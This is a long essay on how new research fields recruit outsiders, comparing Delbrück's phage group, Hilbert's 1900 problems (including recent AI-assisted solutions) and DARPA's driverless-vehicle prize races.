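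Annual meetings kept former students in touch. Eight people attended the first, in Nashville in 1947. From 1950 the meetings took place at Cold Spring Harbor and eventually drew hundreds of people. Phage researchers also sought contact with scientists who studied other viruses. The preface to *Viruses 1950* (1950), the proceedings of a conference, describes an attempt to bring together specialists in animal, plant and bacterial viruses. Participants had to write an intelligible account of their own specialty beforehand and study everyone else's.

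Delbrück modeled the group's manners on Bohr's circle in Copenhagen, where people shared their work and ideas without worrying about who would get the credit. He was also a severe critic, famous for greeting new results with "I don't believe a word of it". Some colleagues preferred experiments to writing, so after he moved to Caltech in 1947, he took them to the institute's marine station and locked them up for three days. His wife, Manny, typed while they harshly criticized one another's drafts, and everyone left with a finished paper. For a scientist who had just changed fields and would soon need a job, that paper may have been as valuable as the training.

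### How many stayed

Hayes gives the best figures on how many students stayed in the field. The course ran every year for 26 years and taught well over 400 students. About 130 people took it in the first ten years, and at least 30 of them (23%) became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists, or about three from each average class of thirteen. The field's first meeting drew eight people, so three more specialists a year made a large difference.

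The figure does not show that the course caused them to stay. Anyone who gives up a summer to study phage is already interested, and some students may have been working on it before they came. Hayes concludes only that the course must at least have confirmed an existing interest. On the other hand, the count leaves out people who took phage methods into other subjects, whom a recruiter might reasonably include.

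Hayes cites a count in which about as many of the phage group's recruits up to 1953 came from the biological sciences as from the physical sciences. The entry problem had the merit of attracting both Hershey, a microbiologist, and Delbrück, a physicist for whom phage was a much bigger change of field.

The sociologist Nicholas Mullins took the group as his main case for a general account of how specialties grow. Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, set out four stages, which Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, summarises:

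1. *Paradigm group*: two or more established scientists come to see a problem in the same new way, perhaps without ever having spoken.
2. *Communication network*: pairs and trios discuss their work regularly, write papers together and take on students.
3. *Cluster*: the members become aware of themselves as a group and gather round leading figures at one or a few institutions.
4. *Specialty*: institutions train people for defined posts in the subject, which no longer depends on who knows whom.

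Before they met, Delbrück and Luria fit the first description well. Their joint summers and the recruitment of Hershey resemble the second, and the group that formed at Caltech and Cold Spring Harbor after the war resembles the third. Mullins tracked four kinds of tie: talking seriously about current research, writing papers together, training a student, and working in the same laboratory. A person with several of these ties to a group will find it harder to drift away than someone who has only published on the same problem. This may explain why the course mattered so much, since strangers drawn in by a good problem need teachers and colleagues to become a cluster.

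The model is less convincing as a recipe. Mullins thought that most groups fail and that success requires a research programme, a leader who organises people, a place to train students and some luck. Harvey objects that Mullins supported the model's wider application with only a few unsystematic examples and never analysed how funding goes to some groups and not others. The model was also built from a successful group, which had a programme, a leader and a training centre. Only a comparison with groups that failed could show which of these made the difference.

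### From phage to DNA

Phage research shed light on the nature of the gene in two famous cases. The first began with the question of what a phage puts into a bacterium to make it produce more phages. In a 1946 lecture, Delbrück admitted failure at the first step, because nobody could count the virus particles inside an infected cell. A. H. Doermann, a fungus geneticist whom Delbrück had recruited at Vanderbilt, solved this by breaking cells open at intervals after infection. He found no infectious particles for about the first twelve minutes. Their number then rose linearly, whereas successive rounds of copying would have made it grow exponentially. The phage evidently changed its state on entering the cell, and the cell assembled new phages from parts.

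Hershey and his colleague Martha Chase then asked which part of the phage carries the hereditary instructions. In an experiment published in 1952, they labelled phage DNA with radioactive phosphorus and phage protein with radioactive sulphur, then let the phages infect bacteria. The DNA went into the cells, and most of the protein stayed outside as empty shells. Since the cells still produced complete phages, it followed that the hereditary material was DNA.

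Oswald Avery and his colleagues in New York had published good evidence for the same conclusion in 1944, when they reported that purified DNA from one type of pneumonia bacterium could give another type a new inherited trait. The phage group learned of this result early. Delbrück and Luria both visited Avery, and in 1943 Avery's brother, who worked at Vanderbilt, showed Delbrück a long letter describing it. Yet they did not act on it, for some good reasons. Chemists then believed that DNA was too repetitive to carry much information, and a trace of protein might have contaminated the samples. Luria later gave a less flattering reason. He said that he and Delbrück were "reacting negatively to biochemistry" and did not much care which substance genes were made of.

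A bridge strategy that selects people for the skills they already have risks making them slow to accept evidence from other disciplines. The phage group's admission test brought in people who could reason about exponential growth, and the group's taste for clean logic made it slow to accept Avery's chemical evidence that genes are made of DNA. Members accepted this conclusion after one of them reached it through an experiment that Hayes considers less rigorous than Avery's. The group also relied on tools from other fields. *Phosphorus-32 in the Phage Group*, by Creager, traces the use of radioactive isotopes in the group's experiments and treats them as essential equipment for postwar biology.

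James Watson, the other example, had studied biology, and by his own account the "legendary figure" of Delbrück in Schrödinger's book drew him to phage. He became Luria's doctoral student in 1947 and spent the next summer with the group at Cold Spring Harbor. On a fellowship in Copenhagen he worked with Ole Maaløe, another of Delbrück's converts. In *The Transfer of Radioactive Phosphorus From Parental to Progeny Phage*, Maaløe and Watson (1951) followed phosphorus from one generation of phages to the next. Two years later, in Cambridge, Watson and Francis Crick worked out the double helix, in which two chains wind round each other and each can serve as a pattern for a new partner. Watson got his question and his training from the phage group, but he had to look outside it for people who could work out the shape of a large molecule.

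### The new physics that never appeared

In 1949 Delbrück still hoped to find a paradox. He told an audience in Connecticut that some features of the living cell, perhaps even its replication, might prove incompatible with a strict application of quantum mechanics. The double helix removed replication, the best candidate, because ordinary hydrogen bonds hold the two chains together and the pairing of their chemical units suggests how a cell could copy them. Gunther Stent, a member of the group, concluded that it had failed in its mission in this one respect. But Delbrück thought the model was obviously right and wrote to Bohr that it equalled Ernest Rutherford's discovery of the atomic nucleus.

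Few of Delbrück's recruits had shared his hope of finding new laws of physics in biology, so few can have been disappointed. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, finds only two molecular biologists whom this hope seems to have motivated, Delbrück and Stent. The others expected ordinary physics and chemistry to explain life. Schrödinger did suggest in his book that biology might reveal "other laws of physics", and Hayes credits this with attracting many physicists. Olby reads the book mainly as a case for a molecular account of the gene. He also reports the historian Edward Yoxen's argument that its first readers thought it was chiefly about whether life obeys the second law of thermodynamics. Physicists who turned to phage took up Delbrück's question about the gene, but mostly without his reason for asking it. Newcomers apparently pick up skills and questions from an entry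 problem much more reliably than they pick up the recruiter's motives.

Delbrück began to leave phage research before the double helix was discovered. Around 1950 he became interested in how organisms sense their surroundings, and he judged that phage was "in good hands". He chose another simple organism, *Phycomyces*, a fungus whose tall stalks grow towards light, against gravity and away from nearby objects. He again organised summer workshops at Cold Spring Harbor. From the mid-1960s on he held eight, each about two months long, and more than 100 people attended. Most of those who joined him came from physics, and no one else in the phage group switched to *Phycomyces*. Its members had become attached to a field with its own questions and careers.

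The second attempt had much less effect, although the recruiter, the summer school and the style of research were the same. Delbrück and his colleagues narrowed down the chemical with which the fungus *Phycomyces* detects blue light, but by his death in 1981 nobody had made a major breakthrough in how it turns a signal into a response. This was partly because the organism made genetic analysis very slow. A phage multiplies in half an hour, whereas a cross between two strains of *Phycomyces* takes several months to yield offspring. One colleague thought that the group had produced many models without strong experiments to support them, and should have developed the fungus's genetics and biochemistry early on. Sensory perception may also be a harder subject, since researchers who used other organisms had no breakthrough either. Still, the comparison is evidence against the idea that a magnetic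 leader can make a new field succeed whatever problem newcomers start with.

### Who made molecular biology

How far the phage group changed biology as a whole is disputed. Much of its story comes from its own members, who wrote a volume of recollections for Delbrück's sixtieth birthday in 1966, and from admirers such as Hayes. Stent presented the group as the main root of molecular biology. John Kendrew, who had worked out the structure of a protein in Cambridge, replied that the field had two roots. The Americans had studied how genes carry information, a British school had studied the three-dimensional structure of large molecules, and Watson and Crick's partnership united them.

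Olby thinks molecular biology had more than two roots. Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation was using the term "molecular biology" for a broad research programme in 1938, the year Delbrück began to concentrate on phage. During the 1930s William Astbury's laboratory in Leeds took the first X-ray photographs of nucleic acids, and Astbury speculated about how their dimensions might explain how genes are copied. Biochemists supplied many of the methods, including chromatography, which separates the components of a mixture. Erwin Chargaff took Avery's result seriously, used chromatography to analyse DNA from several species, and in 1949 disproved the belief that DNA was monotonous. Some biochemists were outraged when a British government working party under Kendrew treated molecular biology as a new subject in 1968, and one of them described molecular biologists as biochemists "practising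 without a licence".

Wyatt (1972), in *When does Information become Knowledge?*, instead reports general agreement that molecular biology began with Avery's paper. The historian Pnina Abir-Am regards the physicists' arrival as a kind of imperialism, in which members of a prestigious science used their instruments to take over a less prestigious one. Olby accepts that status played a part but doubts that the newcomers lacked biological ideas. The founders' training supports him, since Delbrück and Crick were physicists, but Watson, François Jacob and Jacques Monod had trained in biology, Luria in medicine and Max Perutz in chemistry. Olby concludes that only the physicists who immersed themselves in biology had a major influence on the new field.

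The members' recollections are good evidence of what drew them to phage and why they stayed, but not of how much everyone else contributed. Historians who emphasise funding have a strong case, which is compatible with the story of the group. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for Delbrück's visit to Bohr, his move to Caltech and half his salary at Vanderbilt, and it helped to fund the fluctuation test. Without this money, he might not have been able to move from physics into biology.

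The dispute hardly affects the first three links of the chain. Outsiders entered, a substantial share of them stayed, and Hershey and Watson applied what they had learned to the nature of the gene, although nobody reached the new physics that had motivated Delbrück's interest in the gene. Redirection also took place. Olby judges that the teaching of biology and biochemistry changed profoundly within a generation. By 1968 Kendrew's working party was asking for more money and centres of excellence for molecular biology. The University of Cologne built an institute of genetics planned during a phage course Delbrück gave there in 1956, and it ran phage courses every year from 1962. The Cold Spring Harbor course also outlived its original purpose. Johnston's *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course* describes how it became a course in advanced bacterial genetics after new ways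 of manipulating genes appeared in the 1970s.

The group was only partly responsible for this last change. Without the group, the X-ray work in Britain, Avery's discovery and Chargaff's analyses would probably still have led someone to the structure of DNA, perhaps some years later. Its most distinctive contribution was a standard of proof. Stent thought its real achievement in those years was to bring rigorous experimental design and deductive logic to the genetics of microbes, where these methods settled arguments that had lasted a decade or more. Physicists could contribute these methods from their first day, and biologists kept using them after the hope of finding new physics had gone.

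## Publishing a list of problems, as Hilbert did

David Hilbert, a mathematician at Göttingen, presented his problems in one lecture and published the text, whereas the phage group trained its recruits in person for weeks at a time. He described ten unsolved problems at the second International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris on 8 August 1900, and the printed version contained 23. People have worked on them ever since, but almost all of them were already mathematicians.

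According to the historian Jeremy Gray, Hilbert's friend Hermann Minkowski advised him to look into the future in his speech, because people might then still be talking about it decades later. The speech made little impression on the day. Grattan-Guinness writes in *A Sideways Look at Hilbert's Twenty-three Problems of 1900* that Hilbert finished the text too late for the Congress programme and spoke in the section on bibliography and history. An American report called the discussion afterwards "rather desultory". Giuseppe Peano, one of the two people who commented, said that his Italian colleagues had essentially solved the second problem. Hilbert didn't mention his own lecture when he described the Congress to a friend two weeks later. The printed text was more successful, and by 1902 mathematicians could read all 23 problems in German, French or English.

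### What Hilbert looked for in a problem

In *Mathematical Problems* (1900), Hilbert conceded that nobody can reliably judge a problem's value in advance, because it depends on what science gains from the problem, but he still offered some criteria. A problem should be easy to understand, because "what is clear and easily comprehended attracts, the complicated repels us". It should be difficult enough to entice people, but not so difficult that they can make no progress. It should also be a "guide post" towards hidden truths, which in practice meant that work on it should produce methods of wider use.

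A bridge strategy needs problems that meet that last criterion, and Hilbert gave a good example. Pierre de Fermat had asserted that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Hilbert called this a very special and apparently unimportant problem. But while trying to prove it, Ernst Kummer encountered number systems in which a number can factor into primes in more than one way. He introduced "ideal numbers" to restore unique factorisation, and these became central to number theory well beyond Fermat's problem.

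Hilbert also required a solution to establish the answer in a finite number of steps from a finite number of exactly stated assumptions. He accepted a proof of impossibility as a solution too, and was convinced that every definite mathematical problem could be settled in one of these two ways.

### Why mathematicians took the problems up

Hilbert quoted Johann Bernoulli, who had set a problem so that the leading analysts of his time could test their methods and ability. A published problem works as a test only if people trust whoever set it. By 1900 Hilbert was the leading mathematician in Germany, so a young mathematician who solved one of his problems had proof of ability that any professor would recognise. Hilbert's student Hermann Weyl later said that anyone who solved one entered the "honours class" of mathematicians.

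Gray gives two early cases. Serge Bernstein travelled from Paris to Göttingen in 1904 to present his solution to the nineteenth problem, on whether certain equations common in physics have only very smooth solutions. Ludwig Bieberbach, whom Gray describes as opportunistic and power-seeking, wanted the fame, and solved part of the eighteenth by showing that each dimension has only finitely many types of crystal symmetry. Neither had to change discipline or publish in unfamiliar journals. Their pivots, in Hill and colleagues' terms, were probably small, and Hilbert had told them in advance which small pivots would earn the most credit.

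Beyond publishing the list, Hilbert did little to organise the work. Most of his students worked on other subjects, and Graves (2001), reviewing Gray's book *The Hilbert Challenge*, mentions his restraint in suggesting the problems to them. Mathematicians sometimes found each other's results by luck. Teiji Takagi, who had studied in Göttingen in 1900, published a crucial generalisation in number theory in 1920. Emil Artin came across it almost by accident three years later, and Artin's work enabled Helmut Hasse to solve the ninth problem in 1927. A physicist trying to enter biology could not rely on such accidents the way people who already read the same literature can.

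Hilbert was poor at judging which problems were tractable. He expected mathematicians to settle the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, before his seventh problem, which concerns numbers such as 2 raised to the power √2. Two people independently solved the seventh problem in 1934, while the Riemann hypothesis wasn't settled until 2026.

### Cutting up a pyramid

Any polygon can be cut into finitely many pieces that rearrange into any other polygon of the same area. The same question is harder for solids. Euclid knew that two pyramids with equal bases and equal heights have the same volume, but his proof relies on cutting them into ever smaller pieces. Hilbert suspected that no proof could avoid this. In his third problem, he asked for two tetrahedra (pyramids with triangular bases) of equal base and height that could not be cut into finitely many matching pieces.

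Max Dehn, one of Hilbert's students, proved the impossibility before the list's official publication. The modern form of the argument is short. Each angle *a* is assigned a number f(*a*), chosen so that f(*a* + *b*) = f(*a*) + f(*b*) and f(180°) = 0. Each edge of a solid then contributes its length times f of the angle between the two faces that meet there. The sum of these contributions stays the same however one cuts the solid. A cut across an edge divides its length between two pieces, and a cut along an edge divides its angle. Any new edge contributes nothing in total, because the angles around it add up to 180° or 360°.

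Consider two pieces of a cube with sides of length 1. The first is the corner piece cut off by a slice through the three neighbouring corners. The second is the tetrahedron whose corners are the four points visited on a walk along three edges from one corner of the cube to the opposite one.

| | Sliced-off corner | Tetrahedron from the walk |
|---|---|---|
| Area of base | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Height | 1 | 1 |
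| Angles between faces | 90° three times, about 54.7° three times | 90° three times, 60° once, 45° twice |
| Dehn's sum | 3√2 | 0 |

The angles in the last column are all simple fractions of 180°, so f must be zero for each. The exact value of the 54.7° angle is not a rational fraction of 180°, so we can set f to 1 there. The three edges with that angle each have length √2. Since the two sums differ, no one can cut one tetrahedron into pieces that make the other.

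Dehn's idea was ingenious, but it left others with little to do for decades. In 1965 Jean-Pierre Sydler showed that two solids with equal volumes and equal Dehn sums can always be cut into matching pieces, which settled the original question. The first person to solve a listed problem takes nearly all the credit, so an easy problem may recruit only one person. A hard problem may also leave little for others to do. The fifth problem, about continuous groups of transformations, lasted until 1952, yet Gray quotes the mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre as saying that its solution "all but killed the problem".

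### A procedure nobody had defined

In the tenth problem, Hilbert asked for one process that could take any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients and decide, in finitely many steps, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. For example, x² − 2y² = 1 has the solution x = 3 and y = 2, but 2x + 4y = 7 has none, because the left side is always even.

Trying every combination of numbers is not enough. The search will eventually find a solution if there is one, but otherwise it never ends, and the searcher cannot tell whether the equation has no solution or the search has not reached it yet. Nobody found a solution to x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 until 2019, and its numbers have 17 digits.

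A mathematician who had found the process Hilbert wanted could simply have presented it. Proving that no such process exists requires ruling out every possible process, and in 1900 nobody had defined what a process is. The problem met Hilbert's standard of clarity, since any student could understand it, but the difficulty lay in the word "process", which seemed to need no explanation. A number theorist might have worked on such equations for thirty years without noticing that the word needed a definition.

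The definition of a procedure came out of work on a question that was not on Hilbert's Paris list. In 1928, as part of his later work on the foundations of mathematics, Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the *decision problem*: is there a procedure that determines whether any given statement of formal logic is valid? In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that there is not. To do so, each had to define exactly what a procedure is. Turing described an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape one at a time. His and Church's definitions helped to found computer science.

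Logicians could then return to the tenth problem. By 1961 Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson had almost solved it, but their equations needed unknowns as exponents, as in 2ˣ. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, a young mathematician in Leningrad, showed how to do without them. For every computer program, one can therefore write a polynomial equation that has a whole-number solution if and only if the program eventually stops. Turing's work implies that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop, so none can do what Hilbert asked.

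The tenth problem was solved with help from the theory of computation, a subject that Hilbert had not listed. Ruitenburg (2007), reviewing *The Honors Class*, Benjamin Yandell's history of the problems and their solvers, notes that Yandell moved the problem from number theory to foundations because of how it was solved. The solution gave the new theory a famous success in number theory. But crediting the Paris list with founding computer science confuses the tenth problem with the Entscheidungsproblem, which Hilbert posed later.

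### A programme for physics

Hilbert's sixth problem was a whole research programme. He wanted mathematicians to treat physics as he had recently treated geometry, by deriving each theory from a few explicit axioms, and he put probability and mechanics first. He also suggested the more specific task of deriving the laws of continuous matter, such as a flowing liquid, from the motion of atoms.

Mathematicians took up the parts of the sixth problem separately, and probability was the most manageable. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018) describes an early attempt by Ugo Broggi, whose 1907 dissertation under Hilbert proposed two axioms. One gave an event that is certain to happen a probability of one, and the other was the rule for adding the probabilities of mutually exclusive events. Andrei Kolmogorov published the standard axioms in 1933. Yandell, quoted in *The solution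 of the Sixth Hilbert Problem* (2018), thinks axiomatizing probability was a realistic goal but calls the word "mechanics" a "Trojan horse".

Gorban (2018), in *Hilbert's Sixth Problem*, points out that quantum mechanics was already using a different kind of probability when Kolmogorov published his axioms. Probability theorists and quantum physicists worked separately for nearly twenty years, until Richard Feynman explained the conflict to a large audience of probability theorists in 1950. Gorban still considered the step from atoms to fluids unsolved in 2018. In 2025 Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma derived the standard fluid equations from colliding hard spheres in a thin gas, which completes a large part of that step but does not provide axioms for physics as a whole.

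Corry writes in *Hilbert's 6th Problem* that mathematicians seem to have given this problem less attention than any other on the list. Yet it was the only one that Hilbert himself kept working on, from at least 1894 until 1932. He lectured on physics and ran seminars on the structure of matter, but his enthusiasm did not make the problem popular, just as Delbrück's did not bring the phage group over to *Phycomyces*. After a workshop on the problem more than a century later, Corry said that its ideas had proved far more relevant than Hilbert could have conceived. Both judgements can be true, because people in probability, quantum theory and fluid mechanics all did work that fits Hilbert's description, but most of them had their own reasons for doing it. Work can easily fit a programme this broad without having been inspired by it.

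### What grew without the list

The University of St Andrews' *David Hilbert* calls the Paris address "extremely influential" in shaping a hundred years of mathematics. Gray thinks that the problems "surely animated" the great development of algebraic number theory, and that the nineteenth problem reopened the study of partial differential equations, which led to a rich theory.

*Twenty-three Hard Ones* (Davis, 2002), a review of Yandell's book, cites mathematicians who doubted how influential Hilbert's problems were. The geometer Michael Atiyah thought that people can exaggerate the problems' influence, and that Hilbert's own research mattered much more. Vladimir Arnold considered the influence of Henri Poincaré and of Weyl much deeper. Poincaré gave his own survey of the future of mathematics at the 1908 congress in Rome, but he wrote in more general terms, and his suggestions are less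 famous. A numbered list of definite problems evidently makes a lecture easier to remember. But Arnold still ranked Poincaré higher, which suggests that being remembered is not the same as changing a discipline.

Hilbert's list also left out large parts of twentieth-century mathematics. Grattan-Guinness names matrix theory, mathematical statistics and mathematical logic, though he excuses Hilbert because few people worked on them in 1900. He finds it more surprising that the list omitted functional analysis, which treats collections of functions as spaces. Mathematicians were already moving towards it in the 1890s, and within a few years Hilbert himself was heavily involved in closely related work and many of his students were studying what is now called Hilbert space. Graves reports that Gray found little topology in the problems. Applied mathematics hardly appears, and Davis adds that neither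 Hilbert nor Poincaré anticipated the digital computer.

Hilbert did say that his problems were "merely samples", and no one should expect a lecture to predict a century of mathematics. But mathematics also flourished in subjects he left out, so his list at most sped up some subjects relative to others. Grattan-Guinness suspects that the glamour of the problems may have distorted priorities, and quotes Otto Blumenthal, Hilbert's first doctoral student, who said that few of them came from the general state of mathematics or from other people's research. After the Second World War, the Bourbaki group, a circle of mainly French mathematicians who rewrote much of mathematics in axiomatic form, claimed Hilbert as a forerunner, and Gray says that the standing of the problems rose with the group's.

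Hilbert's list did little to recruit people from outside mathematics. The solvers were mathematicians or students on their way to becoming mathematicians. They would presumably have stayed in the discipline anyway, so we can't learn anything about retention from their careers. The list was most successful at leading solvers from individual problems to broader work, above all in number theory, where Takagi, Artin and Hasse produced general theory as well as isolated answers. Mathematics also partly changed direction, becoming more axiomatic, as Hilbert wished. But he also taught, wrote textbooks and led the most important mathematical institute in the world, and no one can separate the effect of one lecture from the effect of his other work.

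### Adding a million dollars

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, published seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for each. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was also on Hilbert's list. Scientific American's *Hilbert Walked so the Clay Mathematics Institute Could Run* explains that a prize problem needs a defined endpoint, so a sponsor could never have offered a prize for Hilbert's last problem, the further development of the calculus of variations (the search for curves or surfaces that make some quantity as small as possible).

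Grattan-Guinness objects to that item too, since one could urge the further development of any branch of mathematics. Scientific American defends Hilbert's looser items, arguing that they helped mathematicians work out what the right questions were. Hilbert's list doesn't consistently support either side. The problem about tetrahedra and the Riemann hypothesis are equally exact, but the first was solved at once, while mathematicians built theories around the second for more than a century. It seems to matter more whether existing methods are enough to solve a problem, which neither a sponsor nor a famous lecturer can know beforehand.

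There is little sign that the million-dollar prizes brought in newcomers. Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture in papers he posted in 2002 and 2003, was already an accomplished geometer, and he refused the money. A prize of this size attracts publicity, but an outsider still needs years of training to have any chance of winning it.

### When AI solves the problems

Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns the zeros of a function, ζ(s), which determine how the prime numbers are spread out. He proposed that every zero outside a known set has real part 1/2. If he was right, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is always close. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate would be off by at most roughly 1.1 million.

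On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers and confirmed it the next day. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the problem had attracted Alpöge since he was a student. He guided the search from a simpler setting, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. On the same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid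 flow, that was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

The Riemann proof meets Hilbert's requirement that a solution take finitely many steps from exactly stated assumptions, but it has not yet provided what he wanted from a good problem. Alpöge published no version that people can read. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at one passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Kummer's failed attempts on Fermat's problem taught number theorists more than this proof has so far, although someone may still extract its main ideas.

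AI systems also solve problems in bulk. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company tried about 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of results. Most results took about three hours of computing at the level of its ChatGPT Pro service. That is one family for roughly every eleven problems tried, so most of the problems remained unsolved. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians who advised the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

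AI models that can solve such problems weaken the incentive on which Hilbert's list depended. Solving a problem on the list showed a mathematician's ability because few people could have done it, and a hiring committee will think less of a result that a model might produce in an afternoon. Newcomers who hand the problem to a model may also learn less. The same concerns apply to problem lists in AI safety.

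Alpöge had wanted to settle the Riemann hypothesis since his student days, and working with an AI model apparently did not discourage him. Newcomers with such a model can attempt problems that once required years of preparation. Hilbert also meant his eighth problem to continue beyond the hypothesis. Once someone had proved it, he wanted mathematicians to test Riemann's formula for the primes more exactly and then perhaps to attack Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A recruiter's list today might be better if it included work that begins after a proof exists, such as finding the ideas in Alpöge's 17 million lines. It is not yet clear whether departments will hire people to do that.

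## Running a prize contest, as DARPA did

Hilbert published his problems and did little to organise the work that followed. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US military, set a date, a place and a cash prize for solving its problem. In March 2004, 15 driverless vehicles raced in the Mojave Desert for $1 million, and all of them stopped within eight miles of the start. Five years later, Google was hiring people who had built such vehicles, to work on cars for civilians.

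The race offered an *inducement prize*, which a sponsor announces in advance for reaching a stated goal. A *recognition prize*, such as a Nobel, goes to work already done. Both kinds can draw researchers to a subject, but the evidence about them differs.

### From an act of Congress to a race

The idea began with section 220 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2001, in which Congress set the armed forces the goal of making one third of their operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. Defense Media Network's *Jump-starting Innovation* quotes the clause, which refers to "unmanned, remotely controlled technology". Vehicles driven by soldiers over a radio link could have met that wording, but DARPA set the harder problem of building a vehicle that drives itself. Its longer-term aim, according to DARPA (2014), was to replace people in dangerous work such as supply convoys.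 A remote driver for every truck would keep soldiers out of danger but save no labour, and an enemy can jam a radio link.

DARPA wanted the contest to attract new people as well as produce a new machine. It had paid for research on self-driving vehicles since the 1980s, and in 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for most of the way while they worked the pedals. DARPA could have given the job to its usual contractors, but it hoped to reach the wider research community, and this was its first major attempt to do so with a prize.

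A prize suits recruiting newcomers to a field because the sponsor doesn't need to know beforehand who can solve the problem. A grant-maker has to choose among applicants and usually judges them by their record in the field, which newcomers lack. DARPA instead required each team to pass some qualifying tests and then get its vehicle across the desert within ten hours, with no human help.

| Race | Course | Field | Result |
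|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert, from Barstow in California to Primm in Nevada | 15 vehicles | None finished; the best covered about 7.5 miles, and nobody won the $1 million |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert in southern Nevada | 195 teams entered, 23 reached the final | Five finished; Stanford won $2 million with a time of 6 hours 53 minutes |
| November 2007 | Streets of a mock city in Victorville, California, with other traffic | 11 finalists | Six finished; Carnegie Mellon won $2 million |

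Carnegie Mellon's *Sandstorm* went farthest in 2004, completing about 5% of the course before it ran wide on a hairpin bend and got stuck. The next day DARPA announced a second race with twice the prize money. In that race all but one of the 23 finalists went farther than *Sandstorm* had. Stanford's car, *Stanley*, averaged 19 miles an hour over the whole distance. The fifth vehicle to finish, a huge military truck called *TerraMax*, needed more than the ten hours allowed.

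### What changed in eighteen months

In both desert races, teams received the route shortly before the start as a list of satellite coordinates. The vehicles had to follow these coordinates, but the harder task was detecting rocks, ditches and bends along the way while driving fast enough to finish in time. Most vehicles did this badly in 2004.

*Stanley* carried five laser scanners on its roof, which measured the height of the ground up to about 25 metres ahead. On a rough track the car pitches and bounces, so two scans taken a moment apart do not line up exactly, and flat ground appears to have a step in it. A simple program that treats any sudden step in height as an obstacle will brake or swerve when the ground is flat, but a program that ignores small steps will hit real obstacles.

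The Stanford team, led by the computer scientist Sebastian Thrun, dealt with this statistically. Their program estimated how much error could have built up between two measurements, and reported an obstacle only if the step was too large for the error to explain. To set the program's many parameters, a person drove the car through the desert while the computer recorded the scans. Any ground the car had rolled over was evidently drivable, so every obstacle the program reported there was a mistake. A learning algorithm could then adjust the parameters to reduce them. The share of safe ground misread as obstacles fell from about one part in eight to about one in 50,000.

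Twenty-five metres is still too short a view for fast driving. A camera has a longer range, but a colour image does not directly show which ground is flat, so the team combined the two. The program used the lasers to identify a safe patch just in front of the car, recorded how that patch looked in the camera image, and then searched the image for similar-looking ground farther ahead. Because it did this continuously, it could adapt when the surface changed from gravel to dried mud. If the camera found no clear road in the distance, the car slowed down.

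This was a victory for machine learning in a field where many engineers had been writing rules by hand, but other approaches also worked. Carnegie Mellon's two vehicles came second and third after people used maps and aerial images in the short time before the start to decide how fast to take each stretch of the route. Some of the general improvement came from practice, since the teams had 18 months to drive in the desert and find out what broke.

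### Why the format drew people in

Open entry brought in people whom few grant committees would have chosen. In 2005, a team from the Gray Insurance Company, a family business in Louisiana, finished a little over half an hour after Stanford's. A DARPA officer later recalled that the first race had brought together students and programmers with "off-road racers, backyard mechanics, inventors and dreamers".

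Other prizes have attracted similar entrants. Challenge Works' (2026) review of research on prizes summarises Luciano Kay's study of the Ansari X Prize, which offered $10 million for a private, reusable, crewed spacecraft that could reach suborbital space twice in two weeks. Of the 26 teams, 18 were "unconventional", meaning roughly that they came from outside the industry. In a smaller contest to build a lunar lander, Kay found that software developers applied their working habits to rockets and arrived at simpler, cheaper designs. The entrants cared more about reputation, publicity and the chance to take part than about the money, though the money attracted the publicity.

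Entrants to the Ansari X Prize spent over $100 million competing for $10 million. Schroeder estimated in 2004 that entrants to DARPA's race spent 50 times the purse. That estimate is rough, since Schroeder's ratio for the Ansari X Prize was 40 and Kay's was about ten. Prize sponsors still clearly get more work than they pay for, but the expense to entrants limits recruitment. Entering a desert race takes a vehicle, sensors and a workshop, whereas anyone with a computer can enter a contest on a shared dataset. Entrants to DARPA's race didn't need credentials, but they did need sponsors of their own.

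Another disadvantage of crowds is that people try less hard when they have more rivals, since each has a smaller chance of winning. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani found this in an analysis of 9,661 online software contests. Adding competitors therefore made the results worse for routine problems, but it improved the best entry for problems that draw on several kinds of knowledge, because more independent attempts made an exceptional solution more likely. Building a self-driving car requires knowledge of mechanics, sensors, mapping and software, so a contest to build one probably benefits from having many competitors.

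Unlike a sponsor who wants one good machine, a recruiter can't ignore the losers, because they are nearly all of the entrants. Two experiments show that a single large prize can produce bolder work but weaken retention. Graff Zivin and Lyons ran a software contest in which some participants competed for a single $15,000 prize and others for the same sum split among the ten best. The single prize led teams to submit proposals that judges rated about 25% more novel. Hofstetter and colleagues invited people who had entered one contest to enter another. Only 37% of those from the winner-takes-all group came back, compared with 50% of those from a group with many smaller prizes, and people who had won nothing made less effort the second time.

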